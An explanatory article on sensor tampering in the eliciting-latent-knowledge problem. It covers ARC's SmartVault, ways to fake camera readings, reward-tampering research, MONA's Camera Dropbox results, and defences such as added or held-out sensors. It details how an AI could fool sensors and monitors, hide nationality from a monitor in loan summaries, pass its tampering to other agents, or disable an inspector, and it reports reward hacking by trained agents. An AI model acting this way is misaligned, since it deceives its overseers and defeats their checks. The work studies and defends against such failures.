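# Sensor tampering in the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem: the vault, the diamond and the definition of tampering

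## The vault, the predictor and the faked picture

Sensor tampering occurs when an AI system fails at a task but makes every sensor show success, so that something other than success causes the readings. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, worry about this because people may have to judge a capable system by its sensor readings alone.

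In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world, including things its cameras do not show. They called this problem ELK and built the report around one motivating example, sensor tampering. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

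The example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators, the parts a machine uses to act on its surroundings. The right combination of actuators can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so she builds an AI to do it. A person could follow some of the AI's possible action sequences, but many are far too complicated, and she needs the AI because the best defences may well be among these.

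### How the vault chooses a plan

The core of the system is the predictor, a learned model. It takes the camera's footage so far and one candidate plan (a sequence of actions), and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that plan. People rate the forecast footage by checking whether the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end of the clip, so they do not need to understand the plan. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, so that nobody has to watch a clip for every plan. The planner, a search procedure, then tries many plans on the predictor and executes the one whose forecast is rated best.

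Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing the search as brute force, and they assume it chooses all the vault's actions at once. A realistic system would act, look and plan again, and would use learned shortcuts in its search. They think neither complication changes the basic problem.

The raters judge a plan only by its predicted footage, before any camera has recorded it, so the plan gains nothing from any effect it might later have on the raters.

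An example with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the search has narrowed to two plans on a night when a burglary is likely. Plan A bolts the door, while Plan B leaves the door alone and replaces the live picture with yesterday's footage.

| Invented figures | Plan A: bolt the door | Plan B: play a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows the diamond in the morning | 97% | 99.9% |
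| Diamond is there in the morning | 97% | 40% |
| Camera shows the diamond, but it is gone | 0% | about 60% |

Under plan A the camera films the room, so the clip shows the diamond exactly when it is there. Under plan B the clip can show the diamond even when it is gone. If a clip scores 1 when it shows the diamond and 0 when it does not, plan A has an expected score of 0.97 and plan B has one of 0.999, so the planner runs plan B. This makes the diamond 2.9 percentage points more likely to appear safe but 57 points less likely to be safe. The score doesn't reflect that loss because it is calculated only from what the clip shows.

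The planner can choose the fake without any wish to deceive, because it ranks plans by a single number. It would have run plan A if bolting the door had scored 99.95%. The fake wins only because it scores higher than the best honest defence, which might not happen on an easy night. But burglars limit how well any honest plan can score, whereas a recording plays just as well with a burglar in the room. A wider search is also more likely to find a plan like the recording.

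The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the story with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. In this version, people reward or punish the AI after each simulated burglary, whereas ARC's vault searches over forecasts, but the same lesson applies. An AI that could easily stop the thief would still get more reward by letting him steal the diamond.

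Christiano and colleagues agree that the owner could avoid the danger by not building a machine that picks plans nobody understands. But they worry that if such machines worked very well, someone would have a strong incentive to build one and might deploy it despite the risk.

### Why the predictor "knows"

A good clip from plan A and a good clip from plan B look the same to the owner, but the predictor has to treat the two plans differently. The hope of solving ELK depends on that difference. If the predictor treated the camera as filming the room all night, it would forecast a 40% chance of seeing the diamond on screen under plan B, because that is how often the diamond would be there to film. The forecast in the example is 99.9%, so something in the predictor's computation must represent the recording.

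Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must "know" about the tampering, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show after the camera has stopped showing the room. They keep the quotation marks and don't formally define knowledge, but they do give informal signs of it. These include that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that the model's predictions are good because of this tracking.

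They also use a deliberately simple model of the predictor's insides, a Bayes net, which is a network of variables joined by probabilities. The predictor takes the early footage and the plan as given, infers likely values for everything else, and reads off the later footage. If a diamond appears on screen because of tampering, the tampering must show up somewhere among the inferred values. They grant that a real neural network will be much messier, but they think it would be odd for a sound method to fail on the tidy case.

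The argument gives more reason to expect the model to represent the recording than to represent where the diamond is. Once the recording is playing, the footage is the same whether or not the diamond has been stolen, so a model that learns only to predict footage has little need to represent the diamond's location, though it might do so anyway. For choosing between plans, however, knowledge of the recording may be enough. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the raters could ask whether the video shows what is happening in the room, and get a true answer, they could reject every plan that involves tampering, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. The question is also clear, because people know what it means for a camera not to be showing the room, and they don't have to settle what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is lying.

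A reporter is an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It is hard to train a reporter that answers from what the predictor has worked out (a direct translator), because a reporter that answers with what a person would believe after seeing the clip (a human simulator) can do equally well in training.

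### The worst-case standard

ARC uses a strict test for ideas about training a reporter, which its researchers describe as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a scenario in which the method produces a bad reporter. The scenario can be unlikely, but it must be coherent and physically possible. If the builder cannot find a flaw in it, the method has failed and the builder must propose another.

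The rule requires the breaker to find a case where the reporter gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a concrete question that the model understands, and where the model "knows" better. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the real one is a fair test, but someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. The builder's method may use only a little more computation than training the same system without any protection, since developers would otherwise have a reason to skip it.

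Christiano and colleagues defend the standard mainly on grounds of timing. A method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work until the systems reach roughly human ability and fail soon afterwards. The warning signs might be hard to see until the danger was close, and if progress were fast there would be no time to devise a replacement. Christiano's group would rather have a method that works however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn. The standard also suits work on paper, because a researcher can rule out many proposals using simplified cases in the time it takes to implement and test one on a real model.

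A counterexample set in the vault refutes the claim that a method always works, but only experiments can show how often the method would fail in practice. The most obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it then answers hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible on its face that this would work, but they reject it because they can describe a case in which it would not. They don't promise that any method can meet the standard of always working, and their report gives Christiano's own estimate of the chance that one can as perhaps 50%.

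### Earlier forms of the worry

The worry predates the vault by years. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an idealised agent and the world and runs whatever program the agent gives it, so that the agent can replace any observation with one it prefers. They argued, mostly without rigorous proof, that agents seeking reward, agents seeking a goal defined by their observations and agents seeking to predict their inputs would all use the box. An agent seeking knowledge would not use it consistently, since the box cuts it off from anything new. If the reward-seeking agent expects a reward of *r*, between 0 and 1, without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to the box's existence. This threshold rises with *r*, from 62.5% when *r* is 0.4 to about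 97% when *r* is 0.97.

Taylor et al. (2016) described the general problem of making a system pursue a state of the world when its training signal arrives only through sensors, which they called "generalizable environmental goals". In their example, a system is supposed to put food in a room, and it learns from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. A printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a fooled person give the same readings as a real sandwich, so the training data doesn't distinguish the two cases. They conceded that a system has little reason to build an elaborate illusion when making a sandwich is easier, but thought it more likely to do so if the task were very difficult, which is also when plan B beats plan A.

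In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky traces the problem to the labels. A person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on a pedestal, and the press ends a causal chain that runs from the strawberry farm through the strawberry to her eyes and her judgement. If she once mislabels a scarf as a strawberry, "whatever gets the button pressed" fits the data better than "strawberry" does, and a learner that can model her will favour it. A convincing plastic strawberry then counts as success. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially their own central counterexample, the human simulator. The vault example adds that the system that picks the bad plan also contains a model that already accounts for the fakery, so the information the human lacks is in the system and the task is to extract it.

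The Arbital wiki entry *Environmental goals* explains the designers' mistake as intending only one effective way to produce the signal, which was to bring about the outcome they wanted, when a more capable agent can find others. Plan B is one of these. It is surprisingly hard to say why plan B is tampering and plan A is a defence, because both end in the same picture, and in two runs out of five plan B even ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

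## Ways the diamond can appear safe when it is not

On an ordinary night, the diamond stays on its pedestal and light bounces off it. A camera lens focuses some of that light onto a photodetector, which turns it into an electrical signal. Software turns the signal into frames and stores them in a file, and a person who looks at the file concludes that the diamond is safe. The predictor forecasts what this file will show.

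The diamond staying in place is itself a link in the explanation of why the camera keeps showing it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, explains that the picture stays steady because the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, so the light coming off them is much the same from one frame to the next.

Someone can break any of these links and still make the diamond look safe in the picture, as long as something later in the chain compensates for the break. In most published variants, a robber does this, though the vault's own actuators could often do it too.

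| Variant | Broken link | What the camera shows | What is true | Device touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen in front of the lens | Light | Diamond in place | Diamond gone | None |
| Altered data | Signal to file | Diamond in place | Diamond gone | Camera software or storage |
| Transistor attack | Signal to file | Diamond in place | Diamond gone | Computer memory |
| Fake diamond | Diamond staying put | A diamond at the end of the clip | Fake on the pedestal | None |
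| Swap between two frames | Diamond staying put | A diamond that never moves | Fake on the pedestal | None |
| Replica exact to the atom | Diamond staying put | A diamond that never moves | A different but identical diamond | None |
| Camera rigged before any theft | Signal to file | Diamond in place, whatever happens | Diamond there at first, perhaps gone later | Camera |
| Screen that tears later | Light | Diamond, then a torn screen | Diamond gone before the tear | None |
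| Screen up before the first frame | Light | Diamond in place | Camera has never filmed the diamond | None |

### In front of the lens

In the simplest fake, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a film on it of the room with the diamond inside, and then takes the diamond. The robber doesn't alter the camera, which works perfectly and accurately records the screen.

The hard part for the robber is putting the screen up unseen. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest for solutions, describes a series of attempts in which the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts. In the tenth, the screen goes up entirely between two frames, so a person watching the video can't notice anything. If the times keep halving, the ninth attempt takes about four thousandths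 of a second and the tenth about two. These two robberies are almost identical, but they produce very different videos, and only the ninth reveals the robbery.

The film also has to match the diamond. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post about detecting such screens, imagines a thief who doesn't know that the diamond has a tiny imperfection, so the diamond on the screen lacks a mark visible in earlier footage. A better-equipped thief uses the real diamond to generate the false readings, which then match in every detail. One commenter adds that a screen some distance from the lens may also fool a second camera, even if nobody intended it to.

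### Inside the camera

Plan B breaks the chain at a later step. The lens may point at an empty pedestal and the photodetector may register it correctly, but the file receives yesterday's footage.

Exploiting a flaw in the camera's software can make the diamond appear safe when it is not. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. A human operator who wants to fool an observer thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. The observer, equally clever, thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. She would have understood the attack if the operator had explained it.

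She could not have understood the transistor attack that way. In that attack, the AI corrupts the computer's working memory under conditions that look harmless, by exploiting a fact about transistors that depends on physical principles people don't know. Christiano and colleagues also give a milder case, in which repeated access to one location in memory corrupts the locations around it, as a first step towards corrupting the camera. People can notice the repeated access, but they don't see why it matters. In the example's invented numbers, people assign tampering a 1% chance given that access, while the predictor assigns it 49%.

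An AI might also keep using a camera it has corrupted. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* suggests that the AI could mislead the owner with video that looks innocent to people, while hiding the information it needs in the video data.

### On the pedestal

If a fake replaces the diamond, the camera and the rest of the system still work, and the camera accurately films the fake. A rater who asked only whether the video shows what is happening in the room could get a truthful yes, so she would also have to ask about the diamond.

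A robber who clumsily swaps the diamond for a fake in the middle of the clip might fool raters who check only the end, but anyone who watched the whole clip would see the swap. In the Alignment Research Center's follow-up, the robber avoids this by noting what the diamond looks like, making an object that reflects light in essentially the same way, and swapping the two between one frame and the next. Every frame shows what was on the pedestal at that moment, but the owner sees what looks like a single stone that never moves.

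The robber can also leave a replica that matches the original down to the position of every atom. No test of the stone would then reveal the theft, because the replica differs from the original only in its history. The pedestal does hold a diamond, but it isn't the owner's. A diamond that nobody steals looks the same in the morning because its atoms are held firmly enough to withstand small jolts. Theft is a far larger disturbance, and the arrangement of atoms on the pedestal is the same afterward only because the robber built the replica to match.

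*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a case in which the fakery continues while people investigate. An AI has secretly built tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk. The sensors can all work correctly and still mislead people, because they record an experiment that the machines have staged.

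### A fake that comes before the theft, or fails after it

The camera can be rigged before the diamond is stolen, or without any theft at all. In one of the 2021 report's cases, a robber who plans to steal the diamond first rigs the camera to always show it, and does this too well for any person to find a clue. He will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Until then the picture is correct, but it would look the same if the pedestal were empty. If he is deterred, the rigged camera will go on showing a diamond that is really there. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault's own actions could rig the camera in this way.

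Their report also describes a robber who puts up a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and is long gone when the screen rips. The owner then learns of the theft from the camera, but too late to stop it. Whether a rater would reject the plan depends on how long the clip runs, because the diamond looks safe until the screen rips.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* considers a screen that is already up before the first observation, and calls this "starting in the Matrix", after the film about a simulated world. Even the early footage that the predictor starts from then shows the screen, so there may be no genuine picture to compare with later ones. The thief can make the screen show whatever would have happened in the real room. The post concludes that this case is unsolvable even in principle, because any method needs some real readings to start from.

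### All the sensors, and the inspector

With more sensors, a plan has more to tamper with, but a single plan can still tamper with them all. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that feeds every sensor whatever it would have recorded if the vault had taken no action, so the sensors cannot reveal the tampering. The plan can then include anything else, provided it doesn't undo the tampering.

A plan can also fool each sensor with a different object. The Alignment Research Center describes a toy grid world where a diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports weight, and two cameras report only the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push around rocks of various colours and weights. If it places diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and, later, an object of the right weight on the plate, the readings are the same as if the diamond had stayed where it was.

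An owner who distrusts her instruments might send someone to inspect the vault and write a report. Christiano and colleagues count this inspector as another sensor. In their worst case, the AI running the vault incapacitates the inspector, probably with help from other AI systems, and writes the report itself.

### People in place of the diamond

Christiano and colleagues use the diamond as a stand-in for human beings. Suppose a powerful AI is in charge and the cameras show people who look safe and seem to have the lives they want. In the normal story, the AI met their needs and protected them, they carried on living, and working sensors recorded it. The 2021 report lists other histories that would give the same footage:

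- The data in the file does not come from the camera.
- The camera's photodetectors fail.
- The camera works but points at a moving picture of a person.
- The camera films machines that look like people.
- The camera films real people, but they are actors who have learned to look happy.
- The original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

Most of these have a counterpart in the vault. The moving picture corresponds to the screen, the human-shaped machine to the fake diamond, and the kidnapper who leaves a lookalike in someone's place to the swap. The actors have no good counterpart, because a diamond on a pedestal is safe, but a person can be alive and plainly visible in the room and still be miserable.

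The neurons are the hardest case to judge, and Christiano and colleagues use two conversations to show where they would draw the line. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because people have no better account of why anyone says 7, and the machines are no more mysterious to them than the ordinary chemistry of neurons. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this by saying that Bob learned the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. That explanation is false if someone has hollowed out the relevant part of his brain and a machine now works out the answer and moves his neurons to say it.

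### Border cases

ARC's test excludes cases where people could reasonably disagree. Christiano and colleagues still discuss several of them, because in each one some claim is clearly false, even when the obvious question has no clear answer.

One example concerns a chair. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields with no lasting objects, while people think of a chair as one thing that persists. If a person asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because she uses the chair's persistence to explain why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. But if someone secretly swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, it would be false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would also be false if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, even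 though people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair.

The ship of Theseus is a philosophical puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have gradually replaced every part. Christiano and colleagues care less about the answer than about having a correct explanation of why the ship still looks the same. The explanation is that people tend to choose new parts that resemble the old ones.

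Suppose people mistakenly believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has something real behind it. If a bioterrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, people would see the same pattern, but the AI should not attribute it to miasma. Christiano and colleagues think the boundary is blurrier here than with the chair, and they would not consider a miasma case a compelling counterexample to a training method.

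In the last case, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Whether the result is a strawberry depends on which arrangements of atoms count as one, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect that question to have an answer. They do expect an answer to the question of where the object came from. Someone who wants an ordinary strawberry wants it to have come from a strawberry plant, and an object that the AI assembled by some unfamiliar process did not. The AI might have made the plant too, so the person can ask where the plant came from, and then where its seed came from. For an ordinary strawberry, these questions lead back to a plant that was clearly a strawberry plant and was growing before the AI did anything strange.

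## Tampering defined by the action taken

The simplest explanation is that plan B is wrong because of the action it takes. It gets into the camera's data and replaces the live picture with a recording, while plan A only moves a bolt. On this view, tampering is a kind of act, such as touching the camera, its wiring or its files, and the owner can prevent it by listing and forbidding such acts.

Security rules often work this way. A bank gives clerks no permission to edit the transaction log, whatever their reason. In the vault, a program can check a plan against such a rule before anything happens, and nobody has to judge the footage or understand the predictor's internal computation. Under this rule, rigging a camera ahead of a theft also counts as tampering, even if the theft never takes place. ARC does not refute this view by name, so a case against it has to draw on examples that ARC built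 for other purposes.

### Forbidden moves in research on reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, come close to giving such a list. They ask when a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to choose actions that earn it reward, gains by interfering with whatever produces the reward. A designer hopes her reward program will match her intentions as long as certain conditions hold. The agent tampers with the program if it influences the program by making one of those conditions fail. Formally, the conditions are a subset of the possible state-action pairs.

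One example is a grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. The agent can flip either number between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. The reward program mistakenly rewards rocks at first, but visiting the user's tile corrects it. The agent is not supposed to step on the number tiles or bypass the user. An agent that maximises its reward does both, setting both numbers to +1 and collecting all the diamonds and rocks. The forbidden moves are easy to list here, but only once someone has decided which tiles count as the reward program.

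For sensors, Everitt and colleagues use a different definition. An agent tampers with what its reward program observes if it changes the relationship between the relevant facts and the observation beyond the range the designer intended. The definition relies on that range rather than on a list of acts. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering. It is tampering if the robot puts a picture in front of the camera, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

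Christiano and colleagues note that the vault's search is a case of what Everitt's group calls current-RF optimization, in which the planner scores every forecast with its current rating model. A plan would gain nothing by changing that model later, so the planner has no reason to tamper with it. A list of forbidden moves might be enough to prevent that kind of tampering, but the vault's problem is with its sensors, because the planner may have a reason to tamper with what the camera shows.

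### A filter on commands

People can't follow many of the vault's plans, so a program would have to enforce the list. It can look for particular commands, but not for "tampering" until someone has defined the word. Suppose the vault has a bolt on the door, a robot arm and a camera with a heated lens, and the owner installs a filter that rejects any plan that sends commands to the camera or changes its files.

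| Invented plan | What it commands | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bolt the door | Door | Passes | An honest defence |
| B: play yesterday's footage | Camera files | Rejects | A fake is stopped |
| C: slide a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens between two frames | Robot arm | Passes | A burglar can take the diamond unseen |
| D: warm the lens to clear fog | Camera | Rejects | The picture stays blurred |

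The filter gets plans A and B right. Plan C is deceptive but passes because the arm carries out every step, and plan D is a harmless repair that the filter blocks. The planner may rank C above A for the same reason it ranked B above A, in which case the filter would only replace one deceptive plan with another.

She could forbid the arm from moving in front of the camera, but it may need to go there to push a burglar away from the pedestal. She could allow commands to the lens heater, but a plan might then overheat the lens and blur the picture while someone swaps the diamond.

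Many acts can be honest or dishonest in this way. Someone can wipe a lens to clean it or to smear it, move a camera to follow a burglar or to avoid filming him, or switch off a light to save power or to hide a theft. In a second grid world in the paper by Everitt and colleagues, each of the agent's first four visits to a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to part of its lens. The fifth visit removes all four fakes, so the same step is tampering the first four times and a repair the fifth. The owner could forbid such acts only when they are meant to deceive, but then the filter would have to recognise deception, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

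### Fakes that touch no sensor

A fake diamond on the pedestal also gets past the filter, since nobody has touched the camera. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned a similar trick in a grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's line of sight with a box and then score twice.

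Every move in this trick is an ordinary step or push. Farquhar and colleagues call such behaviour multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but insufficient alone. A list of forbidden single moves can't stop it without also stopping honest play. A list of forbidden sequences would be enormous, because with four moves available at each of 50 steps, there are 4<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, sequences to classify.

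A designer could instead forbid any box on the squares between the camera and the hole, which might well work in a world this small. But this rule describes an arrangement that blocks the camera's view of the hole, rather than an act. The designer could write it only because she knew the camera had to have that view.

### Tricks that nobody has listed

The owner can forbid only the tricks she thinks of. Her list could omit a software flaw she would have understood, just as the observer in ARC's example missed the one the operator used. Even a list of everything people could think of would omit the transistor attack, which depends on physics they don't know.

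A nearly complete list also protects against a planner less than it seems to. Suppose that 200 fakes would outscore the best honest plan, and that each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the list. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%, and a planner that searches them all will then choose a fake. The chance would be lower if some fakes relied on the same trick, because they would tend to pass or fail together, but a wider search would also find more tricks.

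Farquhar and colleagues say that developers currently deal with most reward hacking by "patching", which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that the behaviour no longer increases it. This works only if someone can detect the behaviour. In their example, an agent trained to make money through a computer discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, but if training continues against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

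Their experiment with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, provides some evidence that a model can obey a ban without achieving the ban's purpose. The model rewrote made-up loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

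After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. In one pair of summaries, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. But the ban doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its summaries.

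### Tampering through another agent

A plan can also leave the forbidden act to another agent. Suppose the vault orders parts for a small robot and sends the robot a program, and the robot later feeds old footage into the camera. The filter doesn't reject the vault's plan, because the plan contains only a purchase and a file transfer, and the commands to the camera come from the robot.

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) says that many tampering plans are frightening only because they create outside agents and delegate the tampering to them. It also offers some hope, because people can closely supervise an AI's actions for signs of delegation. For instance, a supervisor might stop any plan that sends programs out of the building.

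But an honest vault also delegates when it calls the police or orders a new lock. To distinguish these cases from the robot, the supervisor must predict what the other agent will do, which may be no easier than understanding the original plan. A broader rule against causing anyone to touch the camera would also forbid the vault from letting in a cleaner who wipes the lens.

The other agent doesn't have to collude. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a second model, which was no longer learning, make decisions from the first model's rewritten text, and they rewarded the first model according to those decisions. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which led the second model to use nationality in its decisions. The first model would not violate a rule against deciding on the basis of nationality, because it only wrote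 summaries.

### Limiting the AI to plans people understand

The owner could list the plans she allows instead of the acts she forbids. Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a reward program takes the agent's whole history as input and gives reward only while the agent follows one approved policy. In their second grid world, the approved policy is to move one step up, move one step right and then stop. They argue that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward program of this kind can avoid sensor tampering. But a designer who knew such a policy could usually program it directly, and the vault's owner doesn't know one.

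The method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), asks less of the designer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn credit for rewards that come much later, so an agent may learn early steps whose purpose nobody understands. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

*r*<sub>I</sub> + *r*<sub>A</sub>

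where *r*<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and *r*<sub>A</sub> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turned out. Pushing a box in front of the camera earns nothing immediately, and an overseer who sees no use in it gives it no approval. The agent then has no incentive to learn the trick, even if the overseer would never have recognised it as one.

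Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compares two agents using data released with the original work. The agent trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time. The agent trained with MONA and ideal approval never did this, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. However, the ideal approval came from a policy already known to behave well.

When Heath replaced it with approval from a model that had learned to judge actions from examples, the best run again showed no tampering, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had just 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low success rate may be due to too little training. The absence of tampering is also weak evidence, because an agent that can barely do the task may not have trained long enough to learn to tamper.

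MONA also can't prevent a single undesired action that earns a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues count everything the agent does before the next reward or response from its surroundings as one step. ARC's vault chooses all its actions at once, so by this definition its entire plan is a single step. For MONA to help, the owner would have to divide the plan into pieces small enough for people to evaluate accurately.

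She would also lose some good plans. Move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made this move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because people couldn't have foreseen its value. They accept that MONA agents will earn less measured reward than ordinarily trained agents, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. They argue that the trade may be worthwhile once people can no longer trust their evaluations of what an AI has done.

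The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objects that any such limit gives up much of what the AI can do, and that others may not accept it. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to take the risk by letting the AI search just as widely without rewarding it for undermining the sensors. ARC later raised a similar concern about debate and amplification, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. If the best way to plan relies on models that people can't understand, these methods may produce uncompetitive systems rather than systems that tamper. But a large enough competitive disadvantage could still be catastrophic unless developers coordinate.

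This answer doesn't show that a vault limited to understandable plans would deceive its owner. If she can accept weaker protection, the limit may be her best choice.

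## Making the sensors too hard to fool

An owner who wants to use the vault's full capabilities could let the planner consider any plan and make sure that fakes score badly. If the best honest defence outscores every fake, the planner will guard the diamond, and the owner doesn't need a definition of tampering exact enough to classify borderline plans.

This approach tries to make tampering harder than the task itself. The added difficulty only helps if it lowers the score of plans that tamper, because the planner's score doesn't count effort. A plan that takes a thousand steps and rebuilds half the vault to fake the camera image loses no points for its complexity unless the extra steps make the image less likely to look right.

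### More cameras

Suppose the owner installs several cameras that film one another. A robber who slides a screen in front of camera 1 now appears in camera 2's footage, so he has to tamper with camera 2 as well, which camera 3 is filming.

In the earlier example, bolting the door scored 97% and playing a recording scored 99.9%. Suppose each camera needs its own recording, each recording works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, and raters reject a plan if any picture looks wrong. With *n* cameras, the fake scores 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. With 30 cameras it still scores slightly higher than bolting the door, at 97.04%, but a 31st lowers it to 96.95%, and the planner bolts the door. If better burglars cut the bolt's success rate to 50%, the owner would need 693 cameras for the planner to choose the bolt.

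These figures depend on the recordings failing independently. A convincing counterfeit diamond fools every camera in the room, and a change to the computer that stores their footage can falsify all of it. A scale would add more protection than a 32nd camera, because the counterfeit would then need the right weight too. But a replica exact to the atom would pass that test, and the scale's readings may be stored on the same computer.

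Christiano and colleagues think setting up many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. They doubt that the sensors would work against every plan, and they consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

Adding sensors one at a time carries a further risk. Each new sensor stops the fakes that people have noticed, so the vault works better and its owner trusts it more. But the remaining fakes are the ones her sensors miss. The Alignment Research Center warns that systems improved this way could work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

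### A sensor the planner ignores

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes keeping one sensor out of the planner's score. The predictor still forecasts its readings, but the planner chooses the plan *A* that maximises

E[*u*(*O*<sub>after</sub>) | *O*<sub>before</sub>, do(*A*)]

where *O*<sub>before</sub> and *O*<sub>after</sub> are the ordinary sensors' readings before and after the plan, *u* is the rating people would give, and do(*A*) means that the vault carries out the plan. The held-out sensor appears nowhere in this expression. If one plan fools only the ordinary camera and another fools both, the planner is indifferent between them. If fooling the held-out sensor uses anything that could make the main fake more reliable, the planner will leave that sensor alone.

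The owner can therefore compare the two forecasts before the vault acts. If the vault is going to bolt the door, the forecast chance of seeing the diamond is 97% on both cameras. If it is going to play a recording, the chance is 99.9% on the ordinary camera but 40% on a held-out camera that still films the room. The owner can detect the fake from this gap even if nobody understands how the fake works.

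A plan can still fool the held-out sensor by accident. For example, a screen placed far from both cameras would fool both. A commenter on the post points out that adding ordinary cameras can make this more likely. The easiest way to fool one ordinary camera may be to tape a picture over its lens, but the easiest way to fool a whole grid of them may be a counterfeit diamond, which also fools the held-out camera. A held-out sensor of a different kind, such as a scale when the other sensors are cameras, would be a better check.

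An outside thief is a harder problem, because he has a reason to fool every sensor the owner might consult. If he uses the real diamond to generate the false readings, the forecasts may be identical whether or not he steals it. The post conjectures that this case is solvable in principle, since the vault's actions still carry information about the theft, but it offers no solution. A thief who can run the predictor may defeat any method, because he can look up what it forecasts and then do something else.

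The check also wears out with use. If it catches a fake and the owner redesigns the vault until the alarm stops, she may have selected a vault that fools the held-out sensor as well. Even if she starts afresh each time, the earlier failures are evidence that this kind of system tends to fake. Suppose she thinks two situations equally likely:

| Invented figures | Fails the check | Fakes but passes | Honest and passes |
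|---|---|---|---|
| Faking is rare | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Faking is common | 80% | 15% | 5% |

If her first design passes, it has an 80% chance of being honest. The chance falls to 59% for a design that passes after one failure, and to 29% after three. Commenters disagreed about how many times she could safely try again. One argued that a pass remains useful evidence for several rounds, though weaker each time. Another wanted safety teams to treat the check as a last line of defence that should never have to reject a design, because a team that planned on several attempts might fool itself.

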